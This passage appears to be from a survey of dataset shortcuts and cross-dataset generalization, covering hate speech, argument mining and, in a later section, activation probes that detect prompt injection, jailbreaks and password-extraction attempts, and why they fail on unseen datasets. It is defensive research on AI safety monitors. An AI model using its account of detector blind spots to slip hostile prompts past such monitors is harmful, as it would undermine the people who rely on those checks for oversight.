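Size does not explain the pattern. A classifier trained on Razavi, the smallest dataset, reaches 72 and 73 on the other near-random datasets, while one trained on Waseem, ten times as large, reaches 61. But Kumar does not fit a simple division by sampling method, because it is a focused dataset and a classifier trained on it does better on all three near-random datasets than on the other two focused ones.

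The focused datasets also contain more implicit abuse, as Wiegand and colleagues acknowledge. Swear words mean much the same everywhere, so a classifier trained on a dataset full of them would transfer well whatever the sampling method. Comparing the six datasets therefore cannot separate the effect of the sampling method from the effect of the kind of abuse it collects.

### Definitions and text sources as rival explanations

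Wiegand and colleagues merged the labels in all six datasets into the same two classes to remove differences between annotation schemes. Merging cannot remove differences in what the annotators counted as abuse. In Waseem, the tweets labelled "neither" include insults with no sexist or racist content. After merging, those insults are labelled as non-abusive, while similar ones in Founta are labelled as abusive. Some of the loss in accuracy between the two datasets would remain even if both groups had labelled random samples.

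Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko (2020), in *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse*, left the "neither" tweets out of their test for this reason. They trained BERT, an early pretrained language model, on about 160,000 Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or normal. The classifier caught 94% of the tweets labelled abusive in Founta's dataset and 62% of those labelled hateful, but only 35% of the tweets labelled racist in Waseem's dataset and 26% of those labelled sexist. All of these tweets come from Twitter, so the platform does not explain the differences. Founta's definition of abusive language is close to the Wikipedia definition of toxicity, while Waseem's categories are narrower and concern particular groups.

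Each dataset has its own source as well as its own sampling method, so comparing datasets does not isolate the effect of sampling. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, therefore applied both random and topic sampling to one source at a time. Their sources were the Kaggle comments from Wikipedia and a larger Kaggle set of 1.8 million comments from Civil Comments. From each, they drew random samples of 20,000 posts and topic samples of the same size that matched words such as "immigration", "muslim" and "feminism". They then cross-validated a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, on each sample.

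| Source | Sample | Abusive posts | F1 on the abusive class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Random | 9.5% | 65.6 |
| Wikipedia | Topic words | 6.2% | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments | Random | 8.1% | 33.7 |
| Civil Comments | Topic words | 9.3% | 28.9 |
| Civil Comments | The word "Trump" | 13.6% | 38.9 |

*Averages over three samples of each kind, from Razo and Kübler.*

Compared with random sampling, topic sampling lowered F1 by 14 points on Wikipedia and 5 on Civil Comments. F1 differed by 32 points between the random samples from the two sources. On Civil Comments, narrowing the topic from the broad list to a single name raised F1 by 10 points, so the choice of topic mattered more there than the choice between topic and random sampling. Topic words also did not reliably find more abuse, and on Wikipedia they found less than random sampling did.

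Razo and Kübler also weakened the evidence for a link between focused sampling and implicit abuse. In a random Wikipedia sample, 77% of the non-abusive comments contained a word from the lexicon that Wiegand and colleagues used, so that lexicon overstates how much abuse is explicit. With a stricter list checked by three native speakers, the explicit share of abuse on Wikipedia was about the same in both kinds of sample (64% and 65%).

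The experiment does not test the main claim of Wiegand and colleagues, though, because every score comes from cross-validation within one sample. Razo and Kübler left training on one kind of sample and testing on the other for future work. Topic words also separate the classes poorly in their topic samples, unlike "football" in the earlier case, because all the posts match the topic list, including the harmless ones. That probably helps to explain why focused sampling lowered the in-domain score here when it seems to have raised it on Waseem.

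### Harmless texts supply cues as well

A dataset can acquire misleading cues even when it is collected without a keyword search. The Wikipedia comments that Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko used were sampled almost at random, but from talk pages, where editors discuss articles. A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, sorted the comments into 20 topics. Eleven of these were about running Wikipedia, with top words such as "page", "edit" and "delet". They contained 54% of all comments but only 18% of the toxic ones. In one topic about editing pages, 0.4% of 10,471 comments were toxic. A classifier can do well on this dataset by learning to treat comments about editing as harmless, but this helps little in classifying tweets.

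When Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko trained a classifier only on the Wikipedia-specific topics, it detected more of the offensive tweets but labeled many more ordinary tweets toxic, apparently because those tweets did not resemble discussions of editing. The researchers therefore removed the normal comments on those topics from the full training set and tested again.

| Test tweets | All Wikipedia comments | Wikipedia-specific normal comments removed |
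|---|---|---|
| Founta, abusive | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Founta, hateful | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Waseem, sexist | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Waseem, racist | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Founta, normal | 0.96 | 0.97 |

*Share of each class that the classifier labelled correctly, from Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko.*

Results improved for every class of tweets, and macro-averaged F1 rose from 0.89 to 0.91. On held-out Wikipedia comments, F1 stayed at 0.89. Removing comments also changes the ratio of toxic to normal ones, which could affect accuracy by itself. But when the team changed only that ratio, accuracy on offensive and normal tweets moved in opposite directions. The gain on both therefore suggests that the topics of the removed comments mattered.

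The gain is small, and the classifier still missed 70% of the sexist tweets. Removing all comments on the Wikipedia-specific topics, including the toxic ones, gave a score of 0.90 on the tweets. This step needs no labels, so a group could do it before paying annotators and save more than half of the annotation work.

### Hashtags in HatEval

The cues can change even between the training and test parts of one dataset. HatEval, a SemEval 2019 dataset, has 13,000 English tweets about immigrants and women. Atapattu, Herath and colleagues (*Automated Detection of Cyberbullying Against Women and Immigrants and Cross-domain Adaptability*, 2020) trained an ensemble of small BERT-type models on it and got an F1 of only 0.49 on the official test tweets. They then checked how often tweets containing particular hashtags and insults were labelled hateful. For #buildthatwall, the rate was 100% in the training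 and development data and about 20% in the test data.

Atapattu and colleagues merged all the tweets, shuffled them and split them again. The hashtag's rate became about 60% in every part, and F1 rose to 0.73. They treated the reshuffled data as a correction, but the shuffle, like ordinary cross-validation, made the cues in the test data match those in the training data. The score on the official split is a more useful warning of how a classifier may perform on tweets from a new collection.

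In *What Did You Learn To Hate?*, Bourgeade, Chiril and colleagues (2023) found that T5, a general language model, did better on HatEval's test tweets about immigrants when it was trained on Founta's tweets, which do not focus on immigrants, than when it was trained on HatEval's own immigrant tweets. Its macro-averaged F1 was 64.5 with Founta's tweets and 38.7 with HatEval's. The other four models they tried also did better with Founta's. Bourgeade and colleagues attribute this to a shift between HatEval's training and test parts. Neither team established whether the tweets or the annotators' standards had changed, and either change could make the share of a hashtag's tweets labelled hateful fall from 100% to 20%.

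### Newer models and collection methods

The newest classifiers in these experiments date from 2021, and a larger, more recent language model might rely less on topic words. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports better cross-dataset scores for larger models. However, a classifier built on NV-Embed, which uses a large language model to convert texts into vectors, still tended to flag harmless tweets about immigration or Jewish people as hate and to miss hateful tweets in discussions of the American alt-right. A stronger model can represent the difference between a topic and an attack, but it still learns from the labelled examples which of the two to use to predict hate.

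Wiegand and colleagues suggested repairing a dataset by adding random posts that contain the suspect words, since most of those will be harmless. In the football example, the group would need about 3,800 random football posts, nearly twice as many posts as the original dataset contains, to bring the share of abuse among football posts down to the 10% in the rest of the dataset. The repair also works only for words that somebody has noticed.

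Other groups have changed how they search for texts. Gaim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Task Benchmark for Abusive Language Detection in Low-Resource Settings*, collected YouTube comments in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia. They started from a few seed words, including party names, religious terms and insults, and repeatedly added the words with the closest vectors until they had 8,728. They picked 15,000 comments that covered each word at least twice and added 5,000 random ones as a control. Spreading the comments over thousands of words stops any one search word from dominating the dataset. However, the method still depends on which words have vectors close to those of the seeds.

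Rahman and colleagues avoided keywords by pooling, a technique from the evaluation of search engines. They trained 25 models, one for each combination of five kinds of classifier and five earlier hate speech datasets, and ran them on a large random sample of tweets. Any tweet that at least one model scored above a threshold entered the pool, and annotators labelled a random sample of the pool. Selecting only the highest-scoring tweets had produced less varied hate. In the final dataset, 14.1% of tweets were hateful, a higher share than in some keyword-based datasets. For every 100 hateful tweets that contained a word from a list of known hate words, there were another 14.6 that did not, and a search for the listed words would have missed these.

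BERT, trained and tested on the new dataset, had an F1 of 47.8 on hateful tweets with a listed word and 26.7 on those without. The second score is based on only 15 hateful test tweets, of which BERT found four. The gap is plausible, but that is too few tweets to measure it.

Pooling depends on earlier datasets, including Waseem and HatEval, and so on their cues. Annotators can correct some of the resulting errors. If a model trained on Waseem selects a harmless tweet about football, they label it harmless, and the new dataset gains the kind of example that Waseem lacked. But annotators never see hate that all 25 models score low. *ParsHate* (2026), a Persian dataset, partly addresses this. It includes 1,000 tweets for each year from 2013 to 2022, half of them drawn in equal numbers from each tenth of an existing classifier's probability scale, so annotators also see tweets that the classifier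 rated harmless.

In active learning, a classifier trained on a few labelled posts chooses the next batch to label, then trains again on the enlarged set, and the cycle repeats. It needs some positive examples to start, and these usually come from keyword searches. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) tests whether later batches correct the bias of that first set. Silcock and Löwe note that the direction of this bias is hard to predict, and give the example that news stories using the phrase "birth control" lean heavily towards Catholic views of contraception.

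The main test was to detect hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.34% of the comments. The starting set held 50 hateful comments, all aimed at Muslims, and 50 other comments. Hate against Jews, Christians and other groups could enter the training data only through active learning. A common strategy, least-confidence sampling, picks the posts whose predicted probability is nearest to 0.5. With it, the final classifier found 2% of the hateful test comments aimed at groups missing from the starting set, fewer than a classifier trained on randomly chosen posts found. This is probably because an early classifier that has seen only anti-Muslim hate confidently classifies antisemitic comments as harmless, so least-confidence sampling never selects them for labelling.

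Discriminative active learning instead trains a second model to tell labelled posts from unlabelled ones, and picks the posts least like those already labelled. It raised the figure to 55%, with an F1 about as high as any strategy's. But precision stayed below 0.2 for every strategy, so more than four in five flagged comments were not in the target class. On an easier task, sorting news articles by topic, almost every strategy found the missing part. The damage from a biased start therefore depends on how hard the category is to recognise.

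Language models can also replace the keyword list. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used Llama-3.3-70B to select TikTok comments that discussed immigration, leaving a pool of 25,974. GPT-5.2 then labelled 21.8% of the pool as anti-immigrant. The harmless comments are about immigration too, so a classifier cannot separate the classes by topic alone. Comments that the filter wrongly excludes are lost, and so far only another language model, not human annotators, has checked the excluded comments.

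Keyword sampling does not always leave a harmful cue. In *GENDIS*, Koch, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) collected 9,600 YouTube comments from India, Kenya and Nigeria, and annotators marked whether each one referred to gender. For each country, they took 1,500 comments that matched a keyword list (at most 20 per keyword), 1,500 at random, and 200 that matched no keyword. About 66% of the keyword comments referred to gender, compared with about 30% of the random ones. A classifier cross-validated on all the comments had a macro-averaged F1 of 0.83 overall and 0.84 on the random comments alone.

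Two features of the design probably account for this. Nearly half of the training comments were chosen at random, so the training data included ordinary uses of the keywords and many comments without them. The keywords are also references to gender themselves, so a comment that mentions somebody's wife belongs to the category by definition, whereas a tweet can mention football without being abusive.

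The same classifier transferred poorly between countries. Its score on references to gender fell from 0.84 when it was trained and tested within one country to 0.75 when it was trained on two countries and tested on the third. Its score on whether a reference was negative, neutral or positive fell from 0.70 to 0.47. All three countries had the same sampling design and written guidelines, but each had its own languages, keyword list and panel of three annotators.

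## Tests of whether a classifier has learned the category or the dataset

Wiegand and colleagues found the football cue by ranking words, a method that works for a classifier that averages word vectors. A transformer, the kind of network behind BERT and current language models, combines words in context, so a ranked list does not show what the classifier relies on. Researchers test transformers less directly, by evaluating them across many datasets, deleting part of every text, or checking which weights depend on a single dataset.

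### Seventeen datasets of arguments

Argument mining is the automatic search for claims and reasons in text, and its first step is to decide whether a sentence contains an argument. Classifiers for this task ought to transfer well. "Students should study because it improves their grades" has the same form as "People should use less plastic because it pollutes the sea."

Feger, Boland and Dietze (2025), in *Limited Generalizability in Argument Mining*, reviewed 52 datasets published between 2008 and 2024. They kept 17 that were large enough, that they could reproduce, and that label sentences as arguments or non-arguments. The sentences come from sources such as student essays, medical abstracts, Wikipedia, presidential debates, company earnings calls and Twitter. The share of arguments runs from 2% in CE, a Wikipedia dataset, to 83% in AFS, which comes from debate websites. Feger and colleagues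 drew 850 sentences of each class from every dataset, so differences in class balance cannot explain any of the losses. With balanced classes, random guessing gets a macro-averaged F1 of about 0.50.

The datasets were similar in form but covered different subjects. They had similar values for 24 properties of sentences, such as length, readability and the number of nouns, but their vocabularies overlapped little. The Jaccard similarity between two datasets was between 7% and 36%, while for function words such as "the", "against" and "because" it was above 73%. Differences in size may explain some of the low overlap, because the full datasets range from about 1,700 to 87,000 sentences. A vocabulary of 5,000 words that lies entirely inside one of 25,000 has a Jaccard similarity of only 20%.

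The team fine-tuned four models: BERT, its variants RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and WRAP, a model with additional pre-training for argument mining. They trained each model on 1,020 sentences from one dataset at a time and tested it on 340 sentences from each of the 17 datasets, giving 289 pairs of training and test data. They also ran leave-one-dataset-out tests.

| Model | All pairs | Leave-one-dataset-out | All pairs, function words deleted | Leave-one-dataset-out, function words deleted |
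|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRAP | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| BERT | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
| DistilBERT | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.62 |

*Mean macro-averaged F1, from Feger and colleagues.*

When the training and test sentences came from the same dataset, the best model for each dataset averaged 0.79. The averages over all pairs include these 17 scores, and each would be about 0.01 lower without them. Even with the best of the four models for each pair, 62% of the cross-dataset scores were below 0.65 and 8% were below 0.5.

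Some pairs did much better. BERT reached 0.82 when trained on SCIARK and tested on ABSTRCT, both of which draw on scientific abstracts. But RoBERTa and WRAP reached 0.76 and 0.79 on CE's Wikipedia sentences after training on datasets from other kinds of text, so good transfer does not require a shared genre.

The cross-dataset scores are slightly inflated because the team chose each model's settings using labelled development data from the target dataset. A developer without such labels could not do this. The benefit is probably small, since the learning rate was the main setting they varied.

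On average, the classifiers correctly identified 56% of the arguments and 74% of the non-arguments, although both classes were equally common in training. Feger and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the datasets' differing definitions of an argument, which no classifier could reconcile.

### Deleting the function words

The team deleted function words, punctuation, and markers such as "because" from every sentence to find out which words the classifiers needed. This removed about half the words. For example, "They should increase more routes to make people transport more easily" became "increase routes people transport easily". The remaining words mostly show the topic, so a classifier that recognises arguments by how they are built should score much lower on these sentences.

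When models were trained and tested on the same dataset, shortening the sentences lowered scores only a little. Excluding the AEC dataset, the best model on shortened sentences scored about 5 points lower on average than the best model on full sentences. On ABSTRCT, the best score fell from 0.89 to 0.87. Cross-dataset scores barely changed for BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Feger and colleagues conclude that these models rely on shortcuts tied to content words.

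The in-domain result supports them, since content words alone were enough for most of the score, and these are the words that differ between datasets. The cross-dataset result is weaker evidence because the three models averaged 0.56 to 0.58 on full sentences, close to the 0.50 expected from guessing, so their scores had little room to fall. Also, not every content word is a shortcut. Verbs such as "recommend" and "prove" are fair evidence of an argument on any subject, and a classifier that uses them has learned something about the category.

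AEC shows that function words can be shortcuts too. This dataset, drawn from an online debate site, uses five markers ("so", "if", "but", "first" and "I agree that") as signs of an argument. The best classifier scored 0.96 on full sentences, the highest in-domain score, but no more than 0.59 without the markers. A classifier trained on AEC never scored above 0.63 on another dataset. It had learned words related to reasoning, but too few to recognise arguments elsewhere.

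### Pre-training for the task, and training on pooled datasets

WRAP had the highest average, but deleting the function words lowered its score the most (5 points over all pairs) and left it level with the other models, so its lead depended on those words. Its extra pre-training is contrastive, meaning that it moves the vectors of tweets that express similar inferences or information closer together and pushes the others apart. Feger and colleagues take the result as a sign that such pre-training makes a model attend more to the structure of arguments.

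WRAP's results call for caution because Feger and Dietze, who developed it, also built TACO, the Twitter dataset among the 17. Feger's doctoral thesis, *The Limits of Progress* (2025), treats WRAP as a way of turning TACO's definitions into representations, so WRAP could be expected to do well on TACO. In the leave-one-dataset-out test, WRAP scored 0.76 on TACO, while the other models scored between 0.55 and 0.65. Its lead over RoBERTa was 1.3 points across all 17 datasets and 0.7 points without TACO.

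Pooling helped every model, RoBERTa most. Leave-one-dataset-out scores were 5 to 8 points higher than the averages over all pairs. But each pooled training set had 16,320 sentences, 16 times as many as in the pairwise tests, so the gain may come from the amount of data as much as from its variety. Training on a pooled set of 1,020 sentences would have separated these effects. Even with pooling, the best model for each target was on average 12 points below the best in-domain score. The gap was 39 points on AEC but only 2 on FINARG, the earnings calls, where even a classifier trained on the same dataset reached just 0.68.

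A 2026 competition extended the test to larger models. Touché's *Generalizability of Argument Identification in Context 2026*, which Feger helped to organise, gave participants ten of the 17 datasets for training. It ranked their systems on 340 tweets from a revised version of TACO, labelled under three sets of guidelines.

| System | Ten training datasets, held-out sentences | New test tweets |
|---|---|---|
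| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Gemma-2-27B, prompted | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| GPT-5.2, prompted | 0.73 | 0.80 |

*Mean macro-averaged F1 of four of the eight entries, from Touché.*

The fine-tuned systems lost 15 and 22 points. The prompted models, whose weights the teams did not change, did worse on the familiar datasets and better on the new tweets. Fine-tuning had taught the fine-tuned systems something about the ten datasets that did not help on the tweets. The comparison does not show that prompted models transfer without loss, because the two columns are for different texts and the tweets may be easier for them. The organisers anonymised the tweets and added new labels because large models might have seen the public version of TACO in training.

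### A pool in which the source reveals the class

Each of the argument datasets contained both classes. In other tasks, developers often build a training pool by combining datasets that each contain only one class. *When Benchmarks Lie*, written by Max Fomin of the security company Zenity for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, measures how this affects detectors of malicious prompts.

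Fomin's detectors are probes, which are simple classifiers that take a language model's activations as input and leave the model unchanged. Activations are the numbers that each layer computes for every piece of the text as the model processes a prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, Fomin fitted a logistic regression to the 4,096 activations that the last layer computes at the end of the user's message.

The pool has about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. The 47% that are malicious include requests for harmful content, attempts to get a model to ignore its rules, and instructions hidden in emails or other documents. The benign prompts include general questions and emails from the energy company Enron. Fomin merged the smallest dataset with a similar one for the leave-one-dataset-out tests, which left 17 datasets. Six are entirely malicious, five entirely benign and six mixed.

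When every example in a dataset belongs to the same class, anything that identifies the dataset also identifies the class. The 10,114 prompts in the Mosscap dataset are all attempts to extract a password, and all begin with the same instructions to the model about keeping it secret. A probe that recognises those instructions can label every Mosscap prompt correctly, whatever the user wrote. Such a probe scores well in cross-validation because about four-fifths of the Mosscap prompts are in the training folds each time.

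The published make-up of the pool shows how well a classifier could score by recognizing only which dataset each prompt came from. About 61% of the prompts come from single-class datasets. A rule that gave each prompt the more common label in its dataset would be right about 90% of the time. Ranking the prompts by the share of malicious ones in their dataset would give a ROC AUC of about 0.97. The probe's cross-validated AUC is higher, at 0.996, but a rule that ignores the content of the prompts could achieve most of that improvement over chance (0.5).

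Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, tested the extreme case, in which each training set combines one benign dataset with one malicious one, so the source completely determines the class. They trained probes on seven language models, and all the probes were at least 98% accurate on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. A naive Bayes classifier, which only compares how often words and short phrases occur in each class, was more than 95% accurate on most combinations.

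The probes did badly on other datasets. One probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the benign dataset Alpaca and the malicious BeaverTailsEval, was 99.5% accurate in-domain. It correctly classified 86% of the prompts in Dolly, another benign dataset, but only 29% of those in HarmBench and 42% of those in AdvBench, two collections of harmful requests. With a different malicious training set, the HarmBench and AdvBench figures fell to 7.5% and 15%.

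Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rewrite malicious prompts so that each kept its grammatical form and length but asked for something harmless. Probes on three models wrongly flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewritten prompts as malicious. This is a more direct test than a new dataset, because only the meaning changed. The training data partly explains the errors, since all of the benign examples came from one source and hardly any were written in the style of the malicious prompts.

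### Cross-validation against leave-one-dataset-out testing on prompts

The fall in AUC on Llama-3.1-8B also appeared when Fomin trained probes on other language models.

| Language model | Cross-validation | Leave-one-dataset-out | Published gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

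*ROC AUC of the probes, from When Benchmarks Lie. The two AUCs in the last row differ by 16.9 points, not 16.5.*

The four models score almost equally in cross-validation but differ by up to 9 points in leave-one-dataset-out testing. For Gemma and the Qwen models, Fomin chose the layer by its leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, so their AUCs in that test may be slightly too high. It was also hard to predict one model's performance on a single dataset from another's. The probe on Llama-3.1-8B found 99% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of malicious instructions placed in the results of software tools, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B found none.

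Six datasets have official test splits, so Fomin could compare a probe that had trained on the same source with one that had not.

| Dataset | Share malicious | Same source in training | Source left out | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
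| deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

*Accuracy of the probe on Llama-3.1-8B, from When Benchmarks Lie. The two accuracy columns use different samples of each dataset.*

When Enron, a dataset of ordinary emails, was left out of training, the probe wrongly flagged about 17% of its emails as malicious. Much of the remaining email in the training pool came from LLMail and BIPIA, where the emails carry hidden instructions and 100% and 95% of the prompts, respectively, are malicious. The probe had probably learned to treat emails as suspicious, though Fomin did not test this explanation.

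The leave-one-dataset-out AUC pools scores from 17 different probes, so it may compare a malicious prompt scored by one probe with a benign prompt scored by another whose scores are on a different scale. Fomin had little alternative, because a dataset with only one class has no malicious-benign pairs from which to compute its own AUC. Pooling does little harm in ordinary cross-validation, where the five probes train on nearly the same mixture. Some of the 8.4-point gap may therefore reflect mismatched scales instead of worse ranking.

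A related problem is that the accuracy figures all use a threshold of 0.5. The threshold that gave the best F1 ranged from 0.01 on BIPIA and deepset to 0.73 on jayavibhav. On BIPIA, F1 was 17 points lower at 0.5 than at the best threshold. A probe can rank the prompts of a new dataset well and still label many of them wrongly if its scores have all shifted up or down.

The AUC within each mixed dataset avoids both problems, because one probe scores all of the dataset's prompts and the AUC needs no threshold. It ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA to 0.994 on safeguard. The probes therefore rank prompts poorly on some new datasets, and differences in scale do not explain all of the loss. About 10% of the prompts, all benign, occur in more than one dataset, so some left-out prompts were also in the training data. Removing these duplicates would probably widen the gap.

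The strongest objection is that the gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out accuracy might come from the single-class datasets and disappear in a better pool. To test this, Fomin analyzed only the datasets that contain both classes. Across five of them, accuracy was 12.5 points lower in leave-one-dataset-out testing than in cross-validation, with a range from 3.4 to 22.2. Fomin excluded the sixth, BIPIA, because nearly all of its examples are malicious.

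The paper's figures suggest that the probes also trained only on mixed datasets. With BIPIA included, the gap is 41.1 points, which implies a gap of about 91 points on BIPIA itself if the average is weighted by size. The probe in the main experiment was 63% accurate on BIPIA, which is too high for a gap that large. If the probes did train on the five datasets alone, the source was a weak guide to the class, since a rule that used only the source would be 62% accurate and one that called everything benign would be 55% accurate. The remaining gap would then have to come largely from other cues, or from real differences in the texts and labels. The 12.5 points are a difference in accuracy, so they are not directly comparable with the 8.4 points of AUC.

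### Predicting which dataset a text comes from

Fomin trained a logistic regression to predict which dataset a prompt came from, to check whether the source is visible in the activations. It was 89.1% accurate on the raw activations of the last layer, compared with 5.6% for guessing among the 18 datasets and about 14% for always naming the largest. It was 96.6% accurate on features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of numbers. Here the list had 131,072 numbers, of which only about 47 are active at any one point in a text. Researchers hope that each number will correspond to one recognisable pattern, such as role-play or non-English text.

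A dataset-identity classifier is easy to train and needs only source labels. High accuracy shows that the texts contain information the malicious-prompt classifier could use as a shortcut, but not that it uses it. Password-extraction attempts and office emails ought to be easy to tell apart, and a perfect detector would also give them different scores.

Low accuracy at telling two datasets apart does not show that classifiers will do equally well on both. The network that Recht and colleagues trained to distinguish old CIFAR-10 images from new ones did only slightly better than chance, yet classifiers were almost 9 percentage points less accurate on the new images. Testing whether a model can identify the source dataset is most useful when each dataset in a pool contains only one class, because the source then determines the class.

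### Weights that depend on one dataset

Fomin next tried to identify the individual shortcuts. Logistic regression gives each feature j a weight, or coefficient, w_j, and a large positive weight means that the feature pushes the classifier towards "malicious". He trained the classifier on all the datasets, then retrained it once without each dataset i to get w_j^(−i). The coefficient retention of a feature is

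r_j = min_i w_j^(−i) / w_j,

the smallest share of its original weight that the feature keeps when any one dataset leaves the training data. A value near 1 means that no single dataset is responsible for the weight. A value near 0 means that the weight almost vanishes without one of them, and a negative value means that it changes sign. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when jayavibhav was left out.

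Fomin called a feature a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 met this definition on Llama-3.1-8B and 22 on Gemma-3-27B. The Llama count would be 7 at a cut-off of 0.3 and 28 at 0.7.

A simpler way to look for shortcuts is to check whether a feature occurs much more often in malicious prompts than in benign ones. This check would have missed six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama, which occurred at least 1.5 times as often in malicious prompts but still lost their weight when one dataset was removed. The number missed also depends on the cut-off. With a required ratio of 2, the check would have missed only one.

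Retention measures how much a feature depends on one dataset, and a feature can depend on one dataset without being spurious. Six of the Llama shortcuts depended on Mosscap, which supplies nearly all the password-extraction attempts in the pool. A feature that responds to password requests should lose its weight when those requests are removed from the training data, even though it is a fair sign of an attack. Retention is also the lowest of 18 ratios, so a feature with an unstable weight can fall below the cut-off by chance.

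Deleting the features tests whether they matter. When Fomin removed the 14 shortcuts on Llama, the mean AUC over the mixed datasets in leave-one-dataset-out testing went from 0.867 to 0.866. AUC rose by 2.8 points on deepset and fell by 2.4 on jayavibhav. Fomin attributes this to other features that carry much the same information and take over, so he does not claim that the identified shortcuts cause the gap. The cause could still be many weaker shortcuts outside the top 50, which this deletion would not remove.

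### Seven remedies that left the gap open

Fomin also tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on its sources.

| Method | What it does | Change in leave-one-dataset-out accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training | Trains the classifier on a representation from which a second classifier cannot name the dataset | +0.4 |
| Subspace projection | Removes the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
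| Weighting by inverse size | Makes prompts from small datasets count more | −1.0 |
| Weighting by inverse square root of size | Does the same more mildly | −0.5 |
| Weighting by attack category | Gives each kind of attack equal influence | −0.8 |
| Class balancing | Gives malicious and benign prompts equal influence, within datasets or overall | 0.0 or −0.1 |
| Deleting shortcut features (Gemma) | Sets the 22 features with low retention to zero | +0.7 |

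*From When Benchmarks Lie. All but the last are on Llama-3.1-8B.*

None of the methods came close to closing the gap. Fomin did not tune them exhaustively, and adversarial training gave different results with different random seeds, so a better version of one of them might do more.

Subspace projection, which removes the directions that identify the dataset, raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions instead lowered accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the directions that identify the dataset evidently also help to identify malicious prompts.

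In this pool that is close to unavoidable, and a short calculation shows why. Let D be the dataset a prompt comes from, Y its class, and Z a representation from which nobody can tell D. Then

I(Z; Y) ≤ H(Y | D),

where I(Z; Y) is the information that Z gives about the class and H(Y | D) is the uncertainty about the class that remains once the dataset is known. For the 17 datasets, H(Y | D) is about 0.26 bits, while the uncertainty about the class at the start is almost 1 bit. A representation that hides the dataset completely can therefore keep at most about a quarter of the information about the class, whichever method produces it. Methods of this kind have a better chance with datasets that each contain both classes in similar proportions.

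Weighting cannot balance the classes within a single-class dataset either, because the dataset has no prompts of the other class to give more weight to.

Some of the gap may not come from shortcuts. Leaving out a dataset also removes its kind of text from training, and a classifier without shortcuts could still fail on a kind of attack it had never seen. Fomin compared leaving out one dataset with leaving out a whole category. Accuracy on AdvBench and HarmBench, the two datasets of direct harmful requests, was 71.1% when he left them out one at a time and 44.6% when he left out both. Training on one therefore raised accuracy on the other by 26.5 points. For attempts to override a model's rules and for instructions hidden in documents, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about a point more than leaving out one dataset, so the other datasets of the same kind had hardly helped.

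## What changes when labelling guidelines differ

Even a classifier that used no shortcuts and had seen every kind of text could still lose some accuracy on a new dataset, because the group that collected it may have followed different labelling guidelines. These are the instructions annotators use to decide what counts as a positive case.

### One tweet under several sets of rules

The Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID) contains 14,100 tweets. Its guidelines count a tweet as offensive if it contains profanity or a targeted offence, open or veiled. In *I Feel Offended, Don’t Be Abusive!*, Caselli, Basile and colleagues (2020) relabelled OLID for abuse and called the result AbuseEval. They defined abuse as hurtful language that a speaker uses to insult or offend another person or group.

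Other definitions use different criteria. *Toxic, Hateful, Offensive or Abusive?* (Fortuna, Soler-Company and Wanner, 2020) collects the definitions used for six datasets and for Perspective API, a toxicity classifier that Google's Jigsaw unit offers to websites. Perspective defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Waseem and Hovy listed eleven criteria for hate speech, and using a sexist or racial slur is enough to qualify.

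| Tweet | Offensive (OLID) | Abusive (AbuseEval) | Toxic (Perspective) | Hate speech (Waseem and Hovy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I miss you", followed by a sexist slur | Yes | No | Probably not | Yes |
| "I'm sorry but damn she is hot af" | Yes | No | Probably not | Probably not |
| A reply telling someone in England that their "views on gun control stopped mattering in 1776" | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |

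*Labels that follow from each definition. The "abusive" labels of the first and last tweets are the published ones.*

Caselli and colleagues marked the first tweet as not abusive because, without the surrounding conversation, they could not tell whether it was a threat or talk between friends. The second tweet might even count as misogyny in Amievalita, a dataset of tweets about women, because its guidelines list descriptions of women's physical appeal as a form of misogyny. Each label is correct under some definition, so more careful annotators would not remove the differences.

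### The ceiling that conflicting labels set

Suppose two sets of guidelines give different labels to a fraction d of a collection of texts. A classifier that follows the first set perfectly is right under the second wherever the two agree, and wrong everywhere else. Its accuracy on data labelled under the second set is therefore

1 − d.

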